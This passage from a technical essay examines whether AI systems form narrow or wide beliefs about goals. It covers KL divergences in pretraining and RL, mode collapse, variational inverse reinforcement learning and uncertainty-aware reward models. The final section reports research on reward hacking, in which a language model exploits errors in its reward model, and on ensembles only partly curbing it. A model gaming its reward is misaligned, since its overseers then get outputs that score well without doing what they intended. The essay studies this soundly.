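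Balcells and colleagues' results also address an ambiguity in the work on five factors. In those processes, each factor's belief state and the prediction for its next output determine each other, so regression can't show which one a network encodes. Balcells and colleagues included sources where several belief states lead to the same next prediction. For two families of these sources, the activations contained information about the belief state that the next prediction could not supply. But regression can also find structure that a model does not use. In most families, the regression scores were surprisingly high even when the model read sequences with little or no memory. Balcells and colleagues left sources with several factors to future work, so their study does not show whether large models keep their beliefs separate.

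The evidence is weaker for text that looks natural. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A new network with 110 million parameters, trained only on the resulting text, encoded the posterior over the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A second network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in the recent text, and little from learning how it changes.

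### From the source of the data to goals

All these beliefs concern the source of the data, which can have goals of its own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of unlabelled subgoals. Linear classifiers identified the current subgoal from the transformer's activations about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% in deeper ones. An assistant would need similar information about the person it serves. But the transformer had learned only to predict the agents, and a belief about someone else's goal need not affect what a network pursues.

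Meta-reinforcement learning could close this gap. It trains an agent on many related tasks so that the agent learns to work out each new one from experience. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) explains that the agent's ideal belief state then includes a posterior over the unknown task, and the reward function can be part of that task. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that on simple prediction and gambling tasks, such agents behave much like ideal Bayesian agents and carry out similar computations. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes agents in which a recurrent memory estimates the situation and a final layer uses the resulting belief to choose actions.

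An experiment could combine this kind of training with the CoinRun example. In each episode, the researchers would draw new values for the weights *a* and *b* from a known Gaussian prior. The agent would see the noisy total rewards of several runs, some with both the coin and the right-hand end and others with only one of them. The researchers could compute the exact posterior from the formulas for Gaussians. The mix of runs would have to vary between episodes, because it alone determines the covariance, and regression can't detect a quantity that never changes.

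The agent would then choose between the coin and the right-hand end, with the option of first giving up some points to learn which is worth more. Suppose the evidence produces the original CoinRun posterior, but with the mean of *a* one point above that of *b*. An agent with the exact posterior should give up at most 0.38 points for the answer. An agent with a forward-KL fit that treats the weights as independent should give up at most 0.20 points, and one with the mean-field fit at most 0.014. This behavioural measure is necessary because regression can rescale its inputs, so a belief that is consistently ten times too narrow could still give a perfect R².

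Finally, the researchers would edit the activations that encode the covariance, without changing the means or the separate variances, and check whether the agent's price changed as the formula predicts. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a similar test for agents trained by reward, using a random edit of the same size as the comparison. If the price changed as predicted, the agent would have a joint belief about what to pursue and would use it to decide when to ask. If the price did not change, the agent might keep separate beliefs, or the edit might have failed, as it did for some of Ehrlich and colleagues' processes.

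## What pretraining and reinforcement learning push a model towards

Premise 3 is that reverse KL, or something like it, determines which distribution a system ends up with. Whether this holds for language models depends on the stage of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, minimises forward KL. The reinforcement learning that often follows minimises reverse KL, but to a target distribution over outputs, and that target may already have only one substantial peak.

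### Next-token prediction as forward KL

A language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text y gives q(y), the probability the model assigns to that text. Pretraining adjusts the model to make −log q(y) as small as possible on average. If the texts come from a distribution p, this average has two parts:

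E_p[−log q(y)] = E_p[−log p(y)] + KL(p||q)

The pretraining loss is the entropy of the text plus the forward KL from the text distribution to the model's. Changing the model can't affect the entropy, so any reduction in the loss is an equal reduction in forward KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same result for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate demonstrations, and adds that this loss strongly penalises dropping a mode that appears in the data.

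Forward KL also determines how an ideal model should treat hidden causes. Suppose the training texts include commentaries on CoinRun players, of whom 70% go for the coin and 30% for the right-hand end. Let z stand for the kind of player. The probability of the next token is then

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(z | text so far) p(next token | text so far, z)

where the sum runs over the two kinds of player. This is the posterior predictive distribution, an average of the predictions for each z, weighted by the posterior over z. Forward KL is zero only if the model's predictions match it after every opening that can occur in the data. If an opening fits both kinds of player equally well and the next word names the player's destination, the ideal model gives "coin" 70% and "end" 30%. As the commentary reveals more about the player, these predictions shift as Bayes' rule requires.

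A model that gave "end" a probability of only 1% would have a forward KL of 0.78 nats on that word and a reverse KL of 0.31 nats.

Pretraining therefore gives us reason to expect models to keep minority possibilities, and reason to doubt that they are mode-seeking in general. However, the loss penalizes a model only for dropping possibilities that appear in the data. If every player in the archive had gone for a coin at the right-hand end, the model could ignore either explanation without increasing its loss. The loss also constrains the model's predictions rather than its beliefs. A model could get the 70% and 30% right by learning how often each word occurs, without representing the two kinds of player.

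### Reinforcement learning as variational inference

In the next stage, the model generates outputs and a reward function R(y) scores them. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks answers. If training maximised just the average reward, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

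Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀:

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π||π₀)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β makes rewards count for less. This is the opposite of its effect in the Boltzmann model of human choice.

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β E_π[log π(y) − log(π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The product π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all outputs. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

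π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target π*. Dividing by β and rearranging gives log Z = J(π)/β + KL(π||π*). This has the same form as the equation linking the evidence, the ELBO and the KL divergence. The starting model corresponds to the prior, exp(R/β) to the likelihood and J/β to the ELBO.

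Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, and β is 0.1. The starting model's penalty is zero, so its J is its average reward, 0.75, while the target's J is 0.931. The difference, 0.181, is β times the starting model's reverse KL to the target, 1.81 nats.

Reverse KL thus governs this kind of training, as premise 3 requires. But it drops modes only when the family can't match the target or the search fails to find the best match. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the desired distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians and the best policy keeps both. The reward in that example is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the desired distribution to the starting model, which makes π* exactly the desired distribution.

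### Collapse that lies in the target

Many researchers have nevertheless found that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), models trained on problems with checkable answers often become better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. A common explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this explanation overlooks the target. A sufficiently flexible model could match π* under either direction of KL, so we first need to know whether π* is diverse. The unknown Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

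log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

If two answers are equally likely under the starting model, the first term on the right is zero. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The target gives the worse answer a probability of only 0.7%, although its reward is half that of the better one. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, even a gap of 0.1 produces a ratio of e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

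If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β drops out. An answer that starts with 100 times the probability of the other keeps that advantage, whatever the strength of the penalty. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0.

The table shows both effects, along with a case where the better answer starts out rarer.

| β | Reward gap 0.5, equal start (better : worse) | Reward gap 0.5, better answer starts 100 times rarer (better : worse) | Equal rewards, one answer starts 100 times rarer (rarer : commoner) |
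|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 : 1 | 1 : 37 | 1 : 100 |
| 0.2 | 12 : 1 | 1 : 8 | 1 : 100 |
| 0.1 | 148 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 1 : 100 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 : 1 | 220 : 1 | 1 : 100 |

When the better answer starts out rarer, both answers are common in the target only for a narrow range of β around 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate a crossing point of β = 0.132 for a small simulation in which a reward of 0.75 was more likely than a reward of 1.0 under the starting model. The more likely reward under the trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

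*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse only in the sense that every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability. This seems to contradict the point above, but a target with a ratio of 10⁴³ to 1 satisfies that condition.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With the ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which was more likely under the starting model.

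The target explains why training did not make the rarer answer more common relative to the other, but it only partly explains these results. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio of 1 to 2, so 2 should have disappeared only if the starting model almost never wrote it. The target also cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the answer that started out rarer stays rarer under π*. In those runs, the search must have missed the best fit.

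### Why a forward-KL penalty does not solve the problem

Forward KL penalises omissions more strongly, so using it for the penalty looks like an obvious remedy. The objective becomes

E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π₀||π)

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers with equal rewards, β and Λ cancel from the ratio, and the 100-to-1 preference survives again. With unequal rewards, the ratio is less extreme than before. In the example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 1 and 0.5, it is about 10 to 1 at a β of 0.1, compared with 148 to 1. At a β of 0.001 it is about 1,000 to 1.

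This penalty compares the policy with the starting model, but the mass-covering property of forward KL concerns the target distribution that a model is fitted to. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that following the gradient of this objective is not, in general, equivalent to reducing a forward KL to any fixed target.

Minimising the forward KL from π* to the policy would instead be equivalent to supervised training on samples from π*. Those samples are hard to obtain, although some methods approximate them by generating many outputs and training only on the ones with high rewards. Even forward KL would not make the policy's answers diverse if π* is concentrated on one answer. If π* makes one answer 148 times as likely as another, a policy that fits π* perfectly does too, whichever direction of KL is minimised.

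### Changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good outputs and picks one of them, z, as an anchor, usually the one the starting model considers most likely. Every good output y then receives the reward

R(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The rarer a good output was under the starting model, the larger its bonus. For example, when β is 0.1, an answer 100 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. Substituting the reward with these bonuses into the formula for π* gives every good output the same probability.

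In the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format. The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. A chat model trained with MARA on creative requests averaged 4.14 functionally distinct answers with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward-KL penalty. Two standard algorithms averaged 3.96 and 3.88. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve.

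MARA also helped a drug-design model find more unique high-scoring molecules, 6,834 instead of 6,569 on one task, but the number of structurally different groups among them fell from 67 to 59. The method evens out the probabilities of individual outputs, many of which may be close variants of one another.

### Models that cannot match the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a larger role to the limits of the model. When each output is either valid or invalid, π* approaches the filtered model as β falls, which is the starting model with all invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. If the starting model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 0.5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, the filtered model gives the two correct answers about 99% and 1% of the time. The filtered model is as diverse as it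 can be without changing the starting model's preferences among valid outputs.

A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, because doing so can require coordinating choices far apart in a text. Producing one memorised valid output is much easier. As β shrinks, any gain in validity eventually outweighs any loss of similarity to the starting model, so training favours concentrated policies that are nearly always valid.

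Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its last token equals its first, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. If such a policy always produces valid sequences, it can produce at most three different ones, because each middle token has to determine both of its neighbours.

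With β at 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the first token. It put almost none on the other six valid sequences, which hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability. As explained earlier, reverse KL penalizes this omission only lightly. A policy that matches the filtered model on just the remaining 51% has a reverse KL of −ln 0.51, or 0.67 nats. The policy in the same family that best fits the filtered model by forward KL covers the valid sequences much better, but only 39% of its outputs are valid. At a β of 0.1, this forward-KL policy's reverse KL to π* is at least about 5 nats.

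This is the kind of mode-seeking the argument depends on, produced by a restricted family (premise 2) and a reverse-KL fit (premise 3) together. But the restricted family can't explain the final stage of the collapse, in which the policy put 97% of its probability on the single sequence 000 with β at 0.1, and more than 99% with smaller values. A policy that spreads its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the starting model's proportions belongs to the same family, and its output is also always valid. Because it stays closer to the starting model, it has a higher J than always producing 000, whatever the value of β, so the search had stopped short of the best fit.

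Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that conditions on both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered model exactly. Training it from the starting model with a small β still led to collapse. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

### Feedback during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected reward itself. In their simplest model, a policy chooses directly among outcomes, and training follows the slope of the average reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then

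d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

A common outcome receives larger updates because the policy samples it more often. If the starting model gives one correct answer 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, both have an advantage of 0.495, but the update towards the common answer is 100 times larger. Its lead therefore grows even though the rewards are equal.

Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting collapse as inevitable and exponential. With equal rewards, it is slower than exponential because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear. The same equations imply that once the common answer dominates, its lead grows about tenfold when the error rate falls a hundredfold.

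The paper extends its conclusion to training with a KL penalty, but its proof covers only the objective without one. The penalty adds −β log(π/π₀) to each outcome's effective reward, so that reward falls as the outcome's probability rises above its starting value. In this simple model, π* is the only fixed point where every outcome has nonzero probability. The penalty therefore has a balancing effect that the proof leaves out, although π* may itself be lopsided.

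Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, estimated from a group of samples. Without a KL penalty, the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, so an answer with a reward of 1 would become twice as likely as one with a reward of 0.5. The researchers added this correction to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. They tested a language model with four billion parameters on puzzles that have several known solutions, with a KL penalty in each case.

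| Puzzle | Solutions found with GRPO | Solutions found with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on realistic tasks, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. For example, both teams used the same drug-design algorithm as a baseline, and on one task it found 5,433 high-scoring molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment but about one in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

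### How the explanations fit together

All these accounts agree that rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to divide its probability evenly among them. They differ over what should happen when a flexible model is trained with equal rewards and a KL penalty. The analyses by GX-Chen and colleagues and by Dymetman imply that perfect optimisation preserves the starting ratio of the answers' probabilities. Sinha and colleagues expect a common answer to displace the others unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent this. The derivation of π* supports the view that perfect training would preserve the ratio.

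The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe may still explain why actual training ends elsewhere. At the beginning, the policy equals the starting model, so the KL penalty has no effect and the updates follow Sinha and colleagues' equation. A common answer can gain a large lead before the penalty begins to counteract it. By then, the rare answer's updates are small because its probability is small. Similarly, in the work of Soletskyi and colleagues, a shrinking component of a mixture moved too slowly to reach a second mode. This explanation would fit both the collapse of Dymetman's flexible model and the runs that settled on the number 2, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

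*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends the original explanation, that reverse KL is mode-seeking. It argues that GRPO has no entropy bonus and so implicitly aims at a target with all its probability on the highest-reward output. But a forward-KL fit to that target would collapse too, because the target has only one mode. The paper's remedy gives every sampled output in a group a target probability proportional to exp(R/α), with α above zero, and pulls the model towards these probabilities. It therefore changes the target as well as the measure of fit. On difficult optimisation problems, the remedy raised a score for solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images.

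MARA, the frequency correction and this method all change the model's target, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence for its inventors' explanation. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the first account, allows for both causes, since it states that the choice of penalty determines both the target's shape and which divergence training minimises.

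For premise 3, this means diversity collapse does not by itself show mode-seeking. Researchers would need to compute the ratios in π* and find that the trained model was more concentrated than its target to show that it had dropped a mode. They would also need to train the model from several starting points to distinguish its limits from failures of the search.

### Diverse outputs and uncertain goals

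Even a confirmed case would concern outputs rather than goals. In the derivation above, R is a single fixed function and π* is a distribution over texts, so nothing in the formula represents doubt about whether R is the right reward function. π* and a posterior over reward functions both come from Bayes' rule, but one can be narrow while the other is wide. For instance, the assistant that books flights for Alice can be unsure of her preferences and always respond with the same question, or be sure of them and choose at random between equally good flights.

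GX-Chen and colleagues write that diversity "reflects uncertainty over competing hypotheses". That is true of a model that chooses its answers in proportion to its beliefs, as an ideal pretrained model does when its beliefs match the frequencies in the data. But reinforcement learning rewards a model most for always giving the likeliest answer. Suppose the evidence makes one answer to a type of question 70% likely to be correct and the other 30%. A model that answers in those proportions is right 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. With β at 0.1 and the 70–30 split as the starting point, π* gives the likelier answer 99% of the time. The model's answers would then barely vary between attempts, although its belief could remain at 70%.

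Developers can also train the spread of a model's outputs directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) describes a method that counts how often a model gives each answer and rewards the model for matching a known target distribution. A model trained this way to recommend the cheapest flight half the time and the fastest flight the other half would appear undecided about Alice's preferences, even if it had a firm but mistaken belief about them.

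## Tests of approximate posteriors over reward functions

Premise 4 is that an approximate posterior over goals will be distorted. Researchers can test this directly in systems that hold an explicit posterior over what people want. On small problems, they can compare the approximation with samples from the exact posterior.

Such a system can be too sure of the wrong goal for two reasons. The approximation may be far from the exact posterior, which is the fault described in premise 4, or the exact posterior may itself be misleading because it is based on a wrong model of how people choose.

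### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies Bayes' rule to an expert's recorded actions. Its usual likelihood, the Boltzmann model, depends only on the differences between the Q-values of the available actions. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, an expert with β = 1 takes the first 73% of the time, and would do the same if the values were 105 and 104. We can't learn the overall level of the Q-values from these choices, however many we observe, so many reward functions fit them equally well.

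A limited set of demonstrations also leaves the learner uncertain about rewards in places the expert never visited. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of a small grid where the learner knows the reward of every tile except one. An agent in the corner can cut through the unknown tile or go around it, and either route could be best given the single demonstration. An agent that uses the posterior mean values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. A cautious agent that subtracts two standard deviations values the shortcut at 2.7 and goes around. If the posterior were about half as wide, the cautious agent would take the shortcut.

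### A posterior tied to one set of action values

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced a variational method, AVRIL, that avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which define the approximation q. A second network outputs a single set of Q-values. Training maximises

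log-likelihood of the expert's actions − KL(q || prior) + λ log q(implied reward)

The likelihood comes from the second network. The implied reward is the Q-value of an action minus the discounted Q-value of the next one, and λ sets how strongly the two networks must agree. Chan and van der Schaar themselves called the joint fit "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and can't reflect a distribution over reward functions.

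Bajgar and colleagues argue that tying the posterior to one set of Q-values greatly reduces its variance. A simplified case shows how. Suppose the implied reward in some state lies exactly at the centre of q. If s² is the variance of q and s₀² is the prior variance, the terms that depend on s² are

½(1 − λ) ln s² − s² / (2s₀²)

The best value is s² = (1 − λ)s₀². The number of demonstrations does not appear in this result, and if λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero.

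In practice the collapse came at even smaller values of λ. Bajgar and colleagues ran a version of AVRIL on a nine-state grid. With λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. With λ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. AVRIL is therefore a clear case of an overly narrow variational posterior, but the main cause is the shortcut around planning rather than reverse KL.

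### Modelling correlated action values

The newer method, QVIRL, starts from a posterior over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards requires planning.

QVIRL's approximation is a joint Gaussian over the Q-values. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. QVIRL correlates two Q-values more strongly when their embeddings are closer.

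These correlations matter because demonstrations reveal the differences between Q-values but not their shared level. Here the difference is well known and the sum is not, the reverse of the CoinRun ridge. The correlations also affect how uncertain the reward is. Suppose the current Q-value and the best one at the next step each have a standard deviation of 10, and γ is 0.9. The standard deviation of the reward is then about 3 if their correlation is 0.95, but more than 13 if they are uncorrelated.

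QVIRL's objective also differs slightly from the ELBO, which averages the logarithm of each action's probability over q. QVIRL instead takes the logarithm of the average probability. If the expert's probability of taking some action is equally likely under q to be 0.9 or 0.1, the ELBO's term is −1.20 and QVIRL's is −0.69. QVIRL therefore penalises a wide distribution less, so any gain in accuracy may not be due to the correlations alone.

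### Comparison with samples from the exact posterior

Bajgar and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random grids of 64 states. They gave each method five demonstrations of five steps each and compared the results with 5,000 samples from the exact posterior, drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

| Method | True reward within 90% interval | Expert's action probability within 90% interval | Log density of true reward | Distance from MCMC samples |
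|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 | 1.70 |

AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, even though the researchers had chosen λ to match the MCMC samples on ten other grids. QVIRL's intervals were almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration is an average property, however, and QVIRL's predictions for individual states were less accurate. Its predicted action probabilities differed from the reference by a total variation distance of 0.21, not far below AVRIL's 0.25. (This distance is the share of probability that two distributions assign differently.)

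The researchers also derived policies from each posterior and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100. Policies based on the posterior mean scored 75.4 with MCMC, 70.8 with QVIRL and −22.2 with AVRIL. These policies ignore the posterior's width, so AVRIL's means must also have been poor. A cautious policy that maximised its average return over the worst 10% of cases raised AVRIL's score to 36.7.

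Over the worst 10% of rewards under the exact posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7, barely above the 49.0 of its ordinary policy, while MCMC's cautious policy scored 62.1. This suggests that QVIRL is less accurate about unlikely but bad possibilities than about the mean.

In active learning, the system uses its uncertainty to choose the state from which the expert should demonstrate next. Over 30 such queries in the grids, QVIRL's policies improved almost as much as those based on MCMC. AVRIL's stopped improving after about ten queries, apparently because its uncertainty did not update enough to identify informative ones. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task too large for the MCMC method, QVIRL learned much faster when it chose the starting states than when they were random.

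These results count against a general version of premise 4. A variational method can be well calibrated if its family represents the important correlations. But the priors were Gaussian and the exact posteriors seem to have stayed roughly Gaussian, so the tests provide little evidence about whether QVIRL would miss a mode if the posterior had several.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

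The simulated expert in these grids followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and every method used the correct value of β. The tests therefore excluded the second fault by design.

Suppose the assistant that books flights for Alice thinks she is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about time. A cheap flight is worth 1 more to her than a fast one in the first case, and the fast flight is worth 2 more in the second. Alice books the cheap flight three times. The assistant assumes she compared both, but the fast flight was on a second page of results that she never opened.

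Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, each booking has a probability of 73% if Alice cares about price and 12% if she cares about time. Three bookings raise the probability that she cares about price to 99.6%. A correct model would include the fact that Alice had only one flight to choose from, so her bookings are no evidence of how she trades price against time.

| Model of Alice's choice | Exact posterior that she cares about price | Approximation that keeps only one hypothesis |
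|---|---|---|
| Correct: she saw only the cheap flight | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| Wrong: she compared both flights | 99.6% | 100% |

Better inference eliminates the overconfidence when the model is correct, but it only lowers the answer from 100% to 99.6% when the model is wrong. More bookings would concentrate the exact posterior even further.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a person looks only a few steps ahead and so never considers a larger reward further away. A Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the nearer one. In simulations with several kinds of irrationality, assuming the wrong human model harmed reward inference far more than the differences between the irrationalities did.

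A wrong value of β can make a robot overconfident, just as a posterior that is too narrow can. In the rug example, one choice gives the favoured reward a probability of 73% if the robot assumes β is 1, and 99.995% if it assumes β is 10. If that choice was a mistake, the true reward is left with a probability of 27% in the first case and 0.005% in the second. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that, in general, raising the assumed β makes the robot more confident and, after a human mistake, makes the likelihood of the true reward fall exponentially. When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was safer than overestimating it.

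How much a wrong model of human behavior distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while a model of perfectly optimal choice is robust to none. But no standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a human model can be close to the truth and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward. It also gives conditions that rule this out, and in simulations where those conditions were likely to hold, small differences between models caused only small errors.

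Researchers can test the Boltzmann model of human behaviour without inferring rewards, by giving people a known goal and checking whether the model predicts what they do. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

### Reward models that represent uncertainty

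A standard reward model for a language model outputs one score for each response, with no measure of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation can add one. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to a small set of added parameters to get a distribution over each reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people.

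The last-layer version keeps all the correlations between its parameters. If z is the network's embedding of a response, the standard deviation of the reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H combines the prior with the differences between embeddings in the training comparisons. Along directions in which the embeddings of compared responses never differed, the uncertainty stays at its prior value. But the embedding is fixed, so if it doesn't capture some new feature of a response, that feature can't raise the uncertainty.

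*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a method of this kind with two types of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the output changes. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that only add a head to a frozen model did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. Larger models were more overconfident, which limited the benefit of size.

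The study's Laplace method approximates H to save computation. The exact formula gives each comparison a weight of at most one quarter. The method omits these weights, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. A tunable scaling factor can widen the resulting intervals, but it can't restore the differences between the weights.

The reported error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01 for every method. But that measure penalises only bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore used a second score that rewards confident correct predictions. It did not test whether either score predicts how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning.

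#### Variational preference models

Variational preference learning uses a variational autoencoder to model people's preferences. The encoder infers a hidden code for each user from their past choices, and the decoder uses the code to predict rewards. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method can also suffer posterior collapse. With four types of user, the code carried no information at any of the three KL weights they tried, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a model that uses a single reward for everyone.

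In these runs the posterior over the code was as wide as the prior, yet the system predicted the same reward for every user, with no uncertainty about how users differ. This shows that a wide distribution over a hidden variable does not imply a wide distribution over rewards.

Kim and Kim's remedy is to reverse all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes, then train the encoder to give the two users mirrored codes. This prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to about 62%. The original data therefore contained usable information about the users, and the fitting method caused the collapse.

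Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use amortised inference to adapt a reward model to examples in its prompt. The network outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer one response to another. They prove that the best value of its concentration, which measures how narrow the distribution is, is

α₀ + β₀ + N/λ

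where α₀ and β₀ describe the prior, N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With a uniform prior and 16 examples, the concentration is 18 if λ is 1 and 162 if λ is 0.1, which makes the standard deviation around a mean of 0.5 about three times smaller. As with AVRIL, a setting chosen by the designer determines much of the width. The formula also takes no account of how relevant or consistent the examples are, although a trained network may not reach this optimum for every input. More examples raised accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%, but accuracy does not show whether the width is right.

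### Uncertainty about unfamiliar responses

Uncertainty estimates are most useful where a reward model has little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that as reinforcement learning changes a language model, the model's responses inevitably move outside the reward model's training distribution. Its method predicts an interval for each reward and uses held-out data to adjust the interval's width. This calibration is most reliable for responses that resemble the held-out ones.

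Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another signal, since the models may score familiar responses similarly and strange ones differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses this disagreement to find responses outside the training distribution, and cites earlier evidence that this method works.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models directly on preferences, with penalties of different strengths for moving away from the starting model. Each increase in the penalty brought responses closer to the reward models' training data but raised the ensemble's uncertainty. The measure of closeness was crude, since it compared each response with the average training example in one member's embedding. Even so, high disagreement is not a reliable sign that a response is unfamiliar.

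### Errors that ensemble members share

Low disagreement between ensemble members can also mislead, as it would if every CoinRun agent in an ensemble ran to the right. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

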